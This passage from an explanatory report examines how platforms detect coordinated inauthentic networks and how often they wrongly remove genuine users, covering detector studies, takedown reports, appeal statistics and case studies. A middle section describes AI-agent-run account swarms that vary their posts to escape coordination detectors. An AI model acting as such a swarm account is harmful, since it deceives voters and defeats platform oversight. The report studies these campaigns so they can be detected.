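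The study ran five detectors on 20 types of simulated campaign, each generated three times. Three of the detectors look for one trait each (identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting). Each did almost perfectly on campaigns with its trait and about as well as guessing, or worse, on the rest. A fourth looks for overlapping words, and its results mostly fell in between. The fifth compares meaning. It uses a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists even if one is in English and the other in Russian.

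Most of the detectors score a pair of channels by

w = c / √(n₁n₂)

where c is the number of matching posts and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts that the two channels wrote. Two channels with 100 posts each and 10 matches score 0.10, while two news channels with 1,000 posts each and 30 matches score 0.03. Without this correction, large news channels ranked above the campaign because they covered the same events. A channel's final score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

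The detector that compares meaning had an AUC of 1.00 on every high-volume campaign, including those that mixed languages. On two low-volume campaigns its AUC was still 0.94 and 0.87, but the ten highest-scoring channels included on average only one campaign channel in the first case and 0.3 in the second, because the real channels that most resembled each other ranked higher.

### Errors by political side

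Antonakaki and Ioannidis then set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the planted channels and counted the ordinary channels it flagged on each political side. For high-volume campaigns, the meaning-based detector flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels. For the hardest low-volume campaign, it flagged 16.6%, and the errors were uneven across political sides.

| Ordinary channels | Share wrongly flagged |
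|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

With ten planted channels among 195 real ones, this detector would catch eight and wrongly flag about 32, a precision of 20%.

During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, the detector that looks for overlapping words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%), 56% of the aggregators and 8% of Palestinian or Arab channels. So the side most affected by errors changed with the method and the campaign. The groups are small and the researchers assigned the political labels themselves, so these percentages could easily shift.

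Neither detector used the political labels. According to Antonakaki and Ioannidis, the channels most at risk were those whose own posts resembled one another's, such as aggregators that relay the same news agencies and state-aligned outlets that echo each other. A platform that removed channels on this evidence would still remove more from some political sides than others, even if it didn't intend to.

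Some of these errors may be correct detections. The researchers know the true status only of the channels they planted, and they count all the real ones as ordinary. Yet they cite earlier work that found Kremlin-related Telegram channels acting as a coordinated network during the war in Ukraine. If some of the flagged channels do coordinate, the error rates for their groups are too high. However, state outlets that repeat each other under their own names would not be inauthentic, even if they coordinate.

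A platform could even out the errors by setting a higher threshold for groups whose members naturally sound alike, but it would then miss more campaigns that pose as members of those groups. Someone has to decide whether equal treatment of ordinary channels is worth those extra misses. Outside an experiment, the platform would also have to guess the 80% threshold, because it would not know which channels belonged to the campaign.

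### Channels that repeated the story

Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram network to see whether a campaign's audience gets flagged along with the campaign. A language model played 100 channels, each based on a real one, and 20 official and state-media channels replayed their real messages. The campaign's channels posted among them, and some of the simulated channels could read those posts.

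In each of two runs with one type of campaign, 15 ordinary channels published their own version of the invented claim within a day of seeing it. No channel did so when the campaign was not visible to any of them. The meaning-based detector flagged 11 of the 15 (73%) in each run, but it also flagged about half of the channels that had not repeated anything. Repeating the story may have raised a channel's risk of being flagged, although 15 channels per run are too few to be confident of the difference.

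The detectors did badly at everything in this simulation. The meaning-based detector had an AUC of about 0.6, although it had been perfect on the same type of campaign in the real data. The main reason was that one model wrote for all the simulated channels in response to the same news. Their typical similarity score was about 40 times that of the real channels, so the whole network looked like a campaign. The campaign's channels also published more ordinary posts than in the first test, which diluted the signal.

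The simulation is therefore a poor guide to how often a detector would wrongly flag real Telegram channels. It does suggest that detectors that look for similarity could have more trouble telling ordinary posts from a campaign if more people write with the help of language models, because their posts may become more alike.

### AI-run accounts that do not act in lockstep

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that coordination detectors are losing the signal they depend on. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that pursue a shared goal with little human oversight. The accounts have lasting identities and memory, adapt to reactions and vary what they write, so they need not look alike.

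Evidence of such networks is recent and partial. In September 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* summarised a New York Times investigation into campaigns that US officials and security experts traced to Chinese and Iranian state-backed groups and two private Israeli firms. Officials called them among the first campaigns in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. One of the firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 accounts that posted for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. IntelEye says the accounts were defensive research and had little success. If they were research, they were also planted fakes, but they commented on real politics where voters could see them.

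Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, analysed older and newer fake accounts for the NATO centre. It found that the newer accounts interact less with each other and more with prominent real users, and that their comments fit the conversations they join. Cyabra identified the fakes with its own system, so its findings cannot show how many fakes that system missed. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) notes that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

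Much of the coordination researchers can see is still crude. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) found 734,173 coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X. Political claims made up only 0.038% of their posts, and X had already suspended about 97% of the accounts. These results are reassuring about simple networks, but a study of visible coordination would miss networks that hide it well.

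Simulations also suggest that coordinated AI-run accounts may be detectable because they behave alike. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), ten AI operators were told to promote a candidate and a hashtag among 40 simulated ordinary users. The operators' posts had an average similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary users' posts. They also reposted the same items more often than ordinary users did. This happened even when the operators did not know who their teammates were, and USC Information Sciences Institute reports consistent results with 500 agents. But all the operators had the same assignment, and they were not told to hide their coordination.

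This fits the results for high-volume campaigns in *TeleTwin*, where detectors that matched wording or timing failed but the one that compared meaning succeeded. A campaign can vary its sentences more easily than its message. But genuine movements also share a message, so a detector that compares meaning is more likely than one that matches wording to flag people who agree with each other or read the same sources.

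Another approach is to look for machine-written text and then check whether it clusters. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) planted GPT-written messages in real message streams, classified each message separately, and combined the results by user, time and topic. This recovered the clear campaign patterns. Applied to posts about the 2024 US election, the method found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity, but these findings could not be checked against known answers. AI-written text is also weak evidence of deception, since people may use a model to write in a second language.

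*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates campaigns to measure their influence and argues that the evidence lies in how a whole group of accounts behaves over time. Antonakaki and Ioannidis likewise suggest looking at account histories and at who influenced whom, which might separate a campaign from the people it persuaded.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run detectors continuously under public audit, possibly by legal mandate, though they warn that governments could use badly designed mandates to punish platforms selectively. An audit that counted only the fakes a platform caught would, like the NATO centre's purchases, fail to measure how often real accounts are wrongly flagged. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend that anyone using detectors based on meaning report and audit the detectors' errors for each community.

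## What platforms' takedown reports and appeal figures disclose

Platforms can learn more easily than outside researchers how many genuine users they remove by mistake, because those users complain to them and their staff can recheck a sample of removals. They publish reports on takedowns and totals for fake accounts. They also publish figures on errors and appeals, partly because EU law now requires it. Almost none of this information concerns people wrongly removed as part of a covert network.

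### Inside a takedown report

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes 12 networks. One fairly typical entry covers a network in France and Spain. Meta removed 8 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and 6 Instagram accounts belonging to it. About 184,200 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and the operators spent around $21,400 on ads, mostly in US dollars. The entry lists the eight countries the network targeted, summarises its pro-Russian politics and describes its tactics, such as running harmless patriotic ads to attract real followers before showing them political posts. Meta linked the network to freelancers who were "likely working on behalf of Russian individuals".

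Meta is more specific about some operators than others. It attributes a campaign aimed at Armenia's June 2026 election to ANO Dialog, and names a Russian public relations firm that worked with ANO Dialog on another campaign. Elsewhere it mentions only "a Ukrainian expat in Bulgaria" or "actors in Iran". Meta does not grade its findings on a confidence scale, and indicates how confident it is only through words such as "likely" and "we assess". It also publishes technical traces of the networks that can help researchers look for the same operators on other sites.

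TikTok discloses less about its takedowns. *No more secrets* (TechBriefly, 2024) says that since May 2024 TikTok has published them in a separate report, which lists each network's number of accounts and total followers and briefly describes its aim. TikTok counted 15 operations with 3,001 accounts in the first four months of 2024. An earlier disclosure, covered in The Irish Times' *TikTok discovers ‘covert influence operation’ targeting Ireland* (2023), described a network of 72 accounts with 94,743 followers that used divisive posts to "intensify social conflict". Readers can learn the network's size and supposed purpose from these details, but can't judge whether the accounts were fake.

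Account totals are also a poor guide to a network's importance. Of the 1,713 Facebook and Instagram accounts in Meta's 12 networks, 1,259 belonged to the commercial operation in Israel. The 35 fake American personas run from Iran had about 79,400 followers, while the network built around an invented think tank had about 400. Follower totals may include fake accounts.

### Fewer networks, and fewer domestic ones

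In December 2022 Meta announced that it had disrupted more than 200 CIB networks since 2017. Peterson (2022), in *Russia focused on US, Ukraine, Africa with coordinated tactics*, reported that 34 of them came from Russia, 29 from Iran and 13 from Mexico. Meta still gives "more than 200" on its security page, but the figure there also covers espionage, mass reporting and brigading networks, so it isn't an up-to-date count of CIB. The unofficial *META CIB & Threat Dashboard* counts 214 operations in 71 Meta reports from April 2018 to the end of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with more than 200 CIB networks by 2022, unless the dashboard omits some or Meta counted networks that it never described.

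Meta published its takedown reports roughly every quarter until May 2025. It then delayed the next one to change the format, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), and now publishes twice a year.

| Period covered | Published | CIB networks described |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | May 2025 | 3 |
| Second and third quarters of 2025 | December 2025 | about 7 |
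| "First half 2026" | March 2026 | 6 |
| "Second half 2026" | August 2026 | 12 |

The last two labels are the dates when Meta published the reports. The August edition mostly covers January to June, so the table covers 28 networks over about 18 months, or about 19 a year. The average up to December 2022 was about 40 a year. Meta publishes only a selection of networks, so fewer published networks need not mean fewer takedowns. The August report mentions several clusters linked to one Russian company, the Social Design Agency, and describes one of them as an example.

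The kind of network Meta reports has changed too. Two-thirds of the networks it had disrupted by December 2022 targeted people in the country they came from. None of the 12 in the August 2026 report was purely domestic, although the March report included one from Pakistan. But most of the operations TikTok reported in early 2024 were domestic, according to The Day's *TikTok says it removed an influence campaign originating in China* (2024), and Google's recent bulletins list many campaigns about the politics of their own country. The published figures don't show whether domestic operators have left Meta's platforms, Meta is looking for them less, or Meta is leaving them out of its reports.

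### What the reports leave out

Neither company's takedown entries give the number of suspected networks that investigators examined and cleared. The likely number of mistaken removals depends on it. Suppose investigators catch every real operation but also wrongly remove 2% of the innocent networks they examine. If they removed 12 networks after examining 20, probably none of the 12 was innocent, but if they examined 200, about four were.

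The reports also omit how many accounts the platform later restored. Meta said in an October 2022 note that its enforcement statistics include no figures for restored accounts, Pages, Groups or events. A takedown can be right overall and still remove genuine users. Operators of one Russian network in the August report used hacked accounts as well as fake ones, and Meta does not say what happened to the hacked accounts' owners. In December 2025 Meta changed its CIB rule to help genuine communities stay online when an operation had targeted, managed or co-opted them. This suggests that Meta had removed some of these communities under the old rule, but it has not said how many.

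Acting quickly adds to the risk of error. Facebook removed the 2018 Iranian network a week after first detecting it, shortly before the US midterm elections, and Gleicher was unusually open in acknowledging that the company had not finished reviewing the network's posts. If Facebook had published the results of the finished review, readers could have learned how often a quick decision turns out to be right.

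Even a full outside check of one report would give only a rough estimate of the error rate, because the report covers so few networks. If auditors confirmed all 12 takedowns, the true error rate could still be as high as 22%, since at that rate 12 correct takedowns in a row would happen about 5% of the time. If they confirmed 200 out of 200, the upper limit calculated the same way would be 1.5%. A useful estimate would have to pool several years of takedowns.

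### Fake accounts by the hundred million

Meta's two 2026 reports describe the removal of fewer than 4,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts for CIB. By comparison, Meta acted on 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that this quarterly figure had ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion since late 2024. TikTok removed 147,716,518 fake accounts worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026).

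Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives three measures for fake accounts. The first is prevalence, the estimated share of users who are fake, which was about 5% on Facebook in late 2025. The second is the number of accounts Meta acted against. The third is the proactive rate, the share of those accounts that Meta found before a user reported them, which was 99.9% at the end of 2025.

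A proactive rate of 99.9% does not measure accuracy. If software disables a real person's account by mistake, Meta counts it as a fake account found proactively unless somebody later corrects the error. If one in 1,000 of the 1.1 billion removals was wrong, Meta wrongly removed about 1.1 million accounts in three months.

"Fake" is also broader here than in a takedown report, because it includes personal profiles that people create for a business or a pet, which break Meta's rules but may deceive nobody. The totals leave out the millions of sign-ups that Meta blocks every day, so a person wrongly blocked at that stage does not appear in any of the three measures. Meta removes some accounts on the basis of very little behaviour. For example, it removed about 575,000 mass-produced accounts in Pakistan, most of them dormant, because it believed somebody was probably storing them for later use.

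Meta has long left appeals out of its fake-account figures. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) gave the number of appeals and restored items for every policy area "except for fake accounts". In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the accounting firm EY concluded that the company's enforcement figures for late 2021 were fairly stated. EY checked whether Meta counted according to its own criteria, which doesn't establish that the removals were justified.

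### Meta's estimate of its own mistakes

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced looser moderation rules in a post called *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. He wrote that Meta had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and that one to two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded Meta's actions against large spam attacks. It covered posts and other content, so it gives no error rate for fake accounts or CIB networks, though people sometimes quote it as if it described all of Meta's enforcement.

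By August 2025 Meta said it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Its worldwide precision was a little over 90% on Facebook that autumn, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. A drop from one or two mistakes in ten removals to about one in ten is much smaller than a 75% cut. Both can be true if Meta now removes far less. For instance, if the share of removals that were mistaken fell from 15% to 10%, Meta would also need to make 62.5% fewer removals to cut mistakes by 75%. The comparison is rough because one figure is for the United States and the others are worldwide.

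Meta has also given absolute numbers. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article in the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, reported more than 36.5 million wrongly removed items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Averages can make short failures hard to see. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

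### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, along with the number of complaints they receive and decisions they reverse. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free, including about a suspended account, and platforms may not use software alone to decide these complaints. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

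The first reports in a standard format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for eight platforms, five of which appear below. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
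|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100%, which is impossible |

Accuracy (A) is the share of all items that the system classified correctly. Its errors are the violations it missed and the harmless items it flagged. If π is the share of tested items that broke the rules, P is precision and R is recall, then the errors add up to

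1 − A = π(1 − R) + πR(1 − P)/P

and this can be solved for π. The result shows that the platforms did not test the same thing. Facebook and YouTube seem to have measured their systems against everything users post, nearly all of which is harmless. A system that flagged nothing at all would then score about 99% on accuracy, and YouTube's 98.9% is no better than that. X and TikTok seem to have used collections made up mostly of violations. TikTok's figures imply that its systems flagged at least 40% of the few harmless items in the collection, even though its precision was 97.6%.

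Snapchat's three figures can't all come from a single yes-or-no test. Snapchat may have averaged them across countries, and if other platforms did something similar, their figures are less reliable too. Either way, readers can't use these numbers to rank the platforms. The numbers also combine every kind of violation, from nudity to fraud, so they give no specific information about inauthentic accounts.

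Platforms must also send a record of each restriction to a public EU database. Trujillo and colleagues counted about 237 million records for Facebook and Instagram in six months, more than three-quarters of them about accounts. Meta's published precision covers pieces of content, so it leaves out what seems to be the larger part of the company's enforcement in the EU. X reported taking 20.87 million actions on its own initiative under its own rules but put none of them in the database, so its suspensions for platform manipulation are missing from the only place where outsiders could look for them.

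### Why appeals don't give an error rate

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the DSA took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. It is tempting to conclude that platforms are wrong 30% of the time, but people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected. Suppose that wrongly treated users are k times as likely to appeal as rightly treated ones, and that the second review is always correct. If a share v of appeals succeed, the share of all decisions that were wrong is

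e = v / (v + (1 − v)k)

With v at 30%, the answer depends almost entirely on k.

| How much likelier wrongly treated users are to appeal (k) | Share of all decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 46% |
| Equally likely | 30% |
| 5 times | 8% |
| 20 times | 2% |

k may not be above 1, though most people would guess that it is because someone who knows they broke a rule has less reason to appeal. Spammers can file appeals by script, and an ordinary user with a little-used account may not bother. The problem is worse for covert networks, because an operator has every reason to appeal and to sound like a wronged citizen, while a dissident using a false name may be afraid to send the platform an identity document.

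Successful appeals are more useful as a rough minimum for the number of mistaken removals. In the last quarter of 2025 TikTok removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8,360,780, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8%, twice the 2.4% of automated decisions that TikTok's EU report counts as wrong. Part of the gap may arise because the first figure is worldwide and includes human decisions. Platforms can also reinstate an item for reasons other than a mistake. Meta gives the example of a post whose link was malicious when the post was removed but later became safe.

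Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified under Article 21, reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its reviewers saw the disputed content in nearly 3,000 of these cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The rate was 63% for complaints that a platform had left harmful posts online and 52% for complaints about removals. The other 7,378 decisions were defaults, which the centre makes in the user's favour when a platform does not send the content. Counting those as errors would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but they only show that the platform didn't answer properly.

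Account suspensions are the disputes most relevant to takedowns, but they have the least evidence. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, most of them over platforms' account policies. The platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 of these disputes, and the centre overturned 35% of the suspensions in that group. Users chose whether to complain, and the platforms then determined which cases the reviewers could examine. The 35% rate would be too low for the 5,000 disputes as a whole if the platforms supplied content mainly when their case was strong, or if they quietly restored accounts when their case was weakest.

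To review a suspension, the centre asks for the last post that broke the rules. A platform that suspends someone for inauthentic behaviour may have no such post, because its evidence is shared devices or logins. The centre complains that some platforms send things of little use, such as the profile's biography, but in some of these cases there may be no offending post to send. It also can't take disputes about impersonation or hacked accounts, which are two of the more likely causes of wrongful removal.

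### The reasons for withholding detail

Platforms usually give two reasons for their secrecy. One is that detail would help the people they are trying to catch. This is a good reason to withhold some things, because operators adapt. The network in France and Spain, for example, designed its patriotic ads to get around Meta's rules on political advertising. If Meta explained exactly how it connected the 35 fake Americans to Iran, the next group would avoid the same mistake.

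An operator learns nothing useful from totals, such as the number of networks investigators cleared last year or the number of accounts they restored. Meta already publishes information that is more helpful to an adversary, such as the web domains it has linked to a network and the fact that it caught one network even though it used only North American proxy servers. Publishing recall would let operators work out their chances of escaping, but nobody outside the platform could measure it anyway.

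The other reason for withholding data is privacy. Removed accounts may belong to hacking victims or to real people who were wrongly accused, and publishing their names and messages could harm them again. Twitter nevertheless released the posts of many networks it removed, which let outsiders test some of its findings. The privacy argument hardly applies to counts of cleared or reinstated accounts.

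A confidential check would meet both objections. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to undergo a yearly outside audit, as KPMG notes in its comparison of the first rounds. An auditor could draw a random sample of removed accounts, look at the login evidence under a duty of secrecy and publish only how often the evidence supported the removal. The sample would have to include accounts whose owners never appealed. Meta has taken a smaller step by asking its Oversight Board, the body it set up to review its moderation, to examine how it disables accounts. The board had not done this before 2026.

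## Outside researchers' checks of takedowns and accusations

Between 2018 and 2022, Twitter and Facebook gave researchers data on many of the accounts they had removed, so outsiders could examine some takedowns. Twitter opened a public archive in October 2018. By the start of December 2021, it had published 37 datasets on campaigns from 17 countries, with more than 200 million tweets, and that month it added data on eight more operations. Facebook shared data with partners it chose. In July 2018, before removing 32 Pages and accounts, it gave information on them to the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In June 2022, Meta gave the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, data on part of the activity of a network it had linked to Mind Force, an Israeli public relations firm.

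In June 2019 Twitter said it released data only on networks it could reliably tie to a state, and only after checking for hijacked accounts and mistakes in its own analysis. These checks protected genuine users but limited researchers to the cases Twitter was surest of. The company was then challenging up to 10 million accounts a week for platform manipulation, and outsiders could not see that work.

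In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026), DiResta counts more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations that the Stanford group, where she worked, published between 2019 and 2024. One covered accounts run by contractors linked to the Pentagon. She writes that the outside evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes didn't. The analyses were case studies, mostly of networks that platforms had already decided to remove, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

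### Three claims about the 2022 midterm networks

On 26 October 2022 Twitter gave the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, a group of researchers, data on six networks that had posted about the US midterm elections. Analysts from Stanford and DFRLab published their findings six days later.

| Network | Accounts | Tweets | Where Twitter's technical evidence pointed | What the accounts posed as |
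|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10Votes | 5 | 5,832 | Iran | A progressive advocacy group and a Trump supporter |
| EvenPolitics | 37 | 109,410 | Iran | Mostly liberal Americans |
| Follow Back Resistance | 16 | 24,579 | Iran and Israel | Mostly liberal Americans |
| Florida Anti-Rubio | 3 | 396 | China | Left-leaning Floridians |
| #LeadFromWithin | 22 | 255,604 | China | Mostly Trump supporters |
| Pro-China | 1,872 | 310,043 | China, Hong Kong and Singapore | Various, many openly pro-China |

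News reports about such networks often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the accounts were inauthentic, that a particular actor ran them, and that they influenced people.

*Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) presents some evidence of inauthenticity that anyone could check. The profile pictures of all three Florida accounts also appeared elsewhere online, including on Ukrainian dating sites. One of those accounts asked organisers in Tallahassee how to join an abortion-rights rally, then said it would be away on a business trip and asked how to help online. The EvenPolitics accounts promoted a website whose articles seemed mostly copied from newspapers such as the Guardian. The evidence was thinner for the 1,872 pro-China accounts, which the analysts treated as mostly outside their subject. A few accounts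 in the Iran-linked data did not fit with the others, and may have been part of the disguise or wrongly grouped by Twitter.

The analysts depended heavily on Twitter for attribution and could not see its technical evidence. They warned that a skilled operator can fake a location and that a location does not establish that a state was involved. They could add some evidence from outside Twitter. The security company Mandiant had already connected the EvenPolitics accounts to the website and judged, with low confidence, that the operation supported Iranian political interests. One Florida account also posted text and an image that appeared nearly unchanged about 19 hours later on a Facebook Page that Meta has since removed. This is good evidence that the same people ran both, but it doesn't identify them.

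Outsiders could learn much more about influence from the data. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes. This somewhat exaggerates the failure, because the total includes reposts, and on Twitter a like on a repost goes to the original. Likes also varied a lot between networks. The 16 Follow Back Resistance accounts collected 1,359,772 likes, about 55 per tweet, and one of them had 24,319 followers. Even these likes don't show that anyone changed their mind, since the network tried to attract liberals by repeating what they already thought.

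The analysts also looked beyond Twitter, where the main 10Votes account had only 2,244 followers, and found activity that Twitter's like counts would not have revealed. An account that appeared to belong to the same operator was highly active on Reddit and seemed to moderate a political forum there. A Washington television station had quoted a 10Votes tweet, and a candidate for county commissioner in Texas had shared 10Votes' endorsement on Facebook.

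### A real protest with a fake host

The 32 Pages and accounts that Facebook showed DFRLab in July 2018 included a Page called "Resisters", which had created a Facebook event for a protest in Washington against "Unite the Right 2", a white supremacist rally. Facebook (2018) reported that the Page's inauthentic administrators had recruited five legitimate Pages as co-hosts, and that about 2,600 users were interested in the event. Facebook removed the event along with the Page.

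The protest was genuine. Shut It Down DC, one of the groups behind it, said that Resisters had created the event but that local organisers had added their own messages, graphics and videos (DCist, 2018). Mark Lance, a member of the group, told KPBS (2018) that activists had been planning since June, at first mostly offline. Facebook may therefore have been right about the Resisters Page but wrong to remove the event, since the five other Pages had not broken its rule against fake accounts. Facebook said that those Pages had "unwittingly helped build interest" in the event, which treats their organising as part of someone else's campaign.

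Some critics of the removal also got the attribution wrong. An account belonging to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company behind the 2016 interference, had been an administrator of the Resisters Page for seven minutes, and KPBS described the IRA as a co-host of the page. The EFF (2018), a digital rights group, corrected its article after noticing that Facebook had not attributed the accounts to anyone. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, explained that contact with IRA accounts was not enough to attribute the accounts to the IRA, because authentic political groups had also interacted with them. Some of the operators' techniques matched the IRA's, but those techniques were public by then and another group could have copied them.

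### Accounts moved from Russia to Venezuela

Twitter's archive contained an error of the kind Stamos described. In February 2019 the company removed 228 accounts from its IRA dataset because it now believed a different network, in Venezuela, had run them. Yoel Roth, its head of site integrity, wrote that Twitter had "initially misidentified" them. According to Bloomberg News' *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019), the similarities between the two groups included their use of the same obscure broadband phone provider to create accounts.

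The 228 accounts were less than 8% of the more than 3,000 in the dataset, but they had badly distorted the conclusions people drew from it. Most had appeared in mid-2017 and posted heavily, which made the IRA look more active after the 2016 election than before it. The Senate Intelligence Committee displayed a chart of this apparent surge at a hearing in August 2018. Bloomberg News reported that month that stories copied from one partisan American website made up as much as 95% of the IRA's English-language tweets in October 2017. Researchers at Clemson University, who kept their own database of the IRA's tweets, said Twitter's correction undercut these analyses and that the surge had never happened.

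Outsiders without sign-up records had little chance of discovering the mistake, though the Clemson researchers could work out what it had distorted. Patrick Warren, one of those researchers, said that coordinated activity is relatively easy to identify but hard to attribute, even with Twitter's internal data. The correction changed who was considered responsible for the accounts but did not clear them of being inauthentic.

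The new attribution was also incomplete. In June 2019, Twitter said that a commercial entity in Venezuela had apparently run a related group of 33 accounts, which Twitter had also first connected to the IRA. In a statement preserved by ASPI, an Australian think tank, Twitter had said that it could not definitively tie the larger group that included those accounts to a foreign government's operation. So an archive that Twitter said was limited to state-affiliated networks included one that it had traced to a company. Researchers who use the archive to test detectors rely on such labels.

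### Disabled accounts in Tunisia and Egypt

On 29 May 2020 Facebook disabled the accounts of some Tunisian users, telling them they were "not eligible" to use the site and that the decision was final. Tunisian organisations compiled a list of more than 60 accounts, whose owners included journalists, activists and artists but also many people without a large following. Facebook told The Guardian that it had removed "a small number of profiles" because of a technical error and had restored them. The digital rights group Access Now reported in *Transparency required* (2020) that 28 accounts were back by 12 June.

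One week after the accounts disappeared, Facebook announced that it had removed a CIB network of 182 Facebook accounts, 446 Pages, 96 groups and 209 Instagram accounts run by UReputation, a Tunisian communications firm. On the same day, DFRLab (2020) published its own nine-month investigation of the firm. Many people concluded that the activists' accounts had disappeared because of the operation against UReputation. Access Now thought this likely but presented it as a presumption, because Facebook had not explained what the technical error was.

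The DFRLab investigation is strong evidence that the UReputation network existed, but it doesn't establish whether each removed account belonged to it. *Facebook Deactivates Accounts of Bloggers, Journalists, Artists*, an article in the Tunisian outlet Meshkal, points out that neither DFRLab nor Facebook explained how the 182 accounts were connected to the propaganda. A manager of Radyoon, a web radio station whose Page also disappeared, told the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 that the deleted Pages of artists and musicians had nothing to do with UReputation.

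If the 28 restored accounts came from the same sweep and Facebook had left them out of its count of 182, at least 13% of the personal accounts it removed were genuine. If a separate fault disabled them, they are not evidence about the accuracy of the takedown. Only Facebook could say which was true, and rights groups were still asking it for a full public answer on 23 June. The case also gives a reason not to rely on appeals as a measure of error, because several Tunisian users sent Facebook their identity documents and still lost their appeals.

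Access Now also reports that a September 2019 operation against CIB in Egypt disabled the accounts of the activist Hend Nafea, the artist Ganzeer and the journalist Ahmad Hasan al-Sharqawi. This case links wrongful removals to CIB enforcement more directly than the Tunisian case does, though Access Now mentions it only briefly. In a third case, from June 2020, Syrian activists protested the removal of thousands of accounts and pages opposed to Bashar al-Assad. Facebook seems to have removed those under its rules on terrorist content, so they should be counted separately.

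### The Hamilton 68 list

Outside researchers can also make false accusations. Hamilton 68 was a public dashboard that displayed the hashtags, topics and links most used by about 600 Twitter accounts "linked to Russian influence efforts online". The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project hosted by the American think tank German Marshall Fund, ran it from August 2017 to December 2018 and kept the list of accounts secret. Reporters and senators cited the dashboard as evidence that Russian bots were pushing American political hashtags.

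The Hamilton 68 dashboard's makers started from three kinds of accounts: openly pro-Russian users, users who spread disinformation in step with Russian state media, and apparent bots that boosted Russian themes. They then scored other accounts by how much those accounts interacted with these networks, and kept the most closely involved. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* estimated that the list was at least 98% accurate, so that at most 12 accounts might not be relevant. It counted an account as correct if it was relevant to the network, and it included people who took part unknowingly in that network. An American who often shared Russian state media out of conviction could therefore count as a correct entry.

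In late 2017, Twitter worked out which accounts the Hamilton 68 dashboard tracked from the requests the dashboard sent to Twitter's data interface. Matt Taibbi published the staff's emails in *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (Racket News, January 2023). Of the 644 accounts, 36 were registered in Russia, and many of those were associated with the state broadcaster RT. Staff judged most of the rest to be "legitimate people", largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. Between a fifth and a third were nearly inactive or spammy. Roth wrote that the dashboard would "take conversations in conservative circles on Twitter and accuse them of being Russian".

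Taibbi is a hostile source who calls the project a scam, and the figure of 36 is weaker evidence than he suggests, because an operator in Russia can register an account elsewhere. But Twitter's staff did not rely on that figure alone, and the dashboard's makers accept that the list included genuine Americans. In a later fact sheet, the Alliance for Securing Democracy says it warned readers at the time that some of the accounts were real users, and it blames the press for ignoring these warnings. A clarification published at the time, *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, did say that the dashboard "does not 'track bots'".

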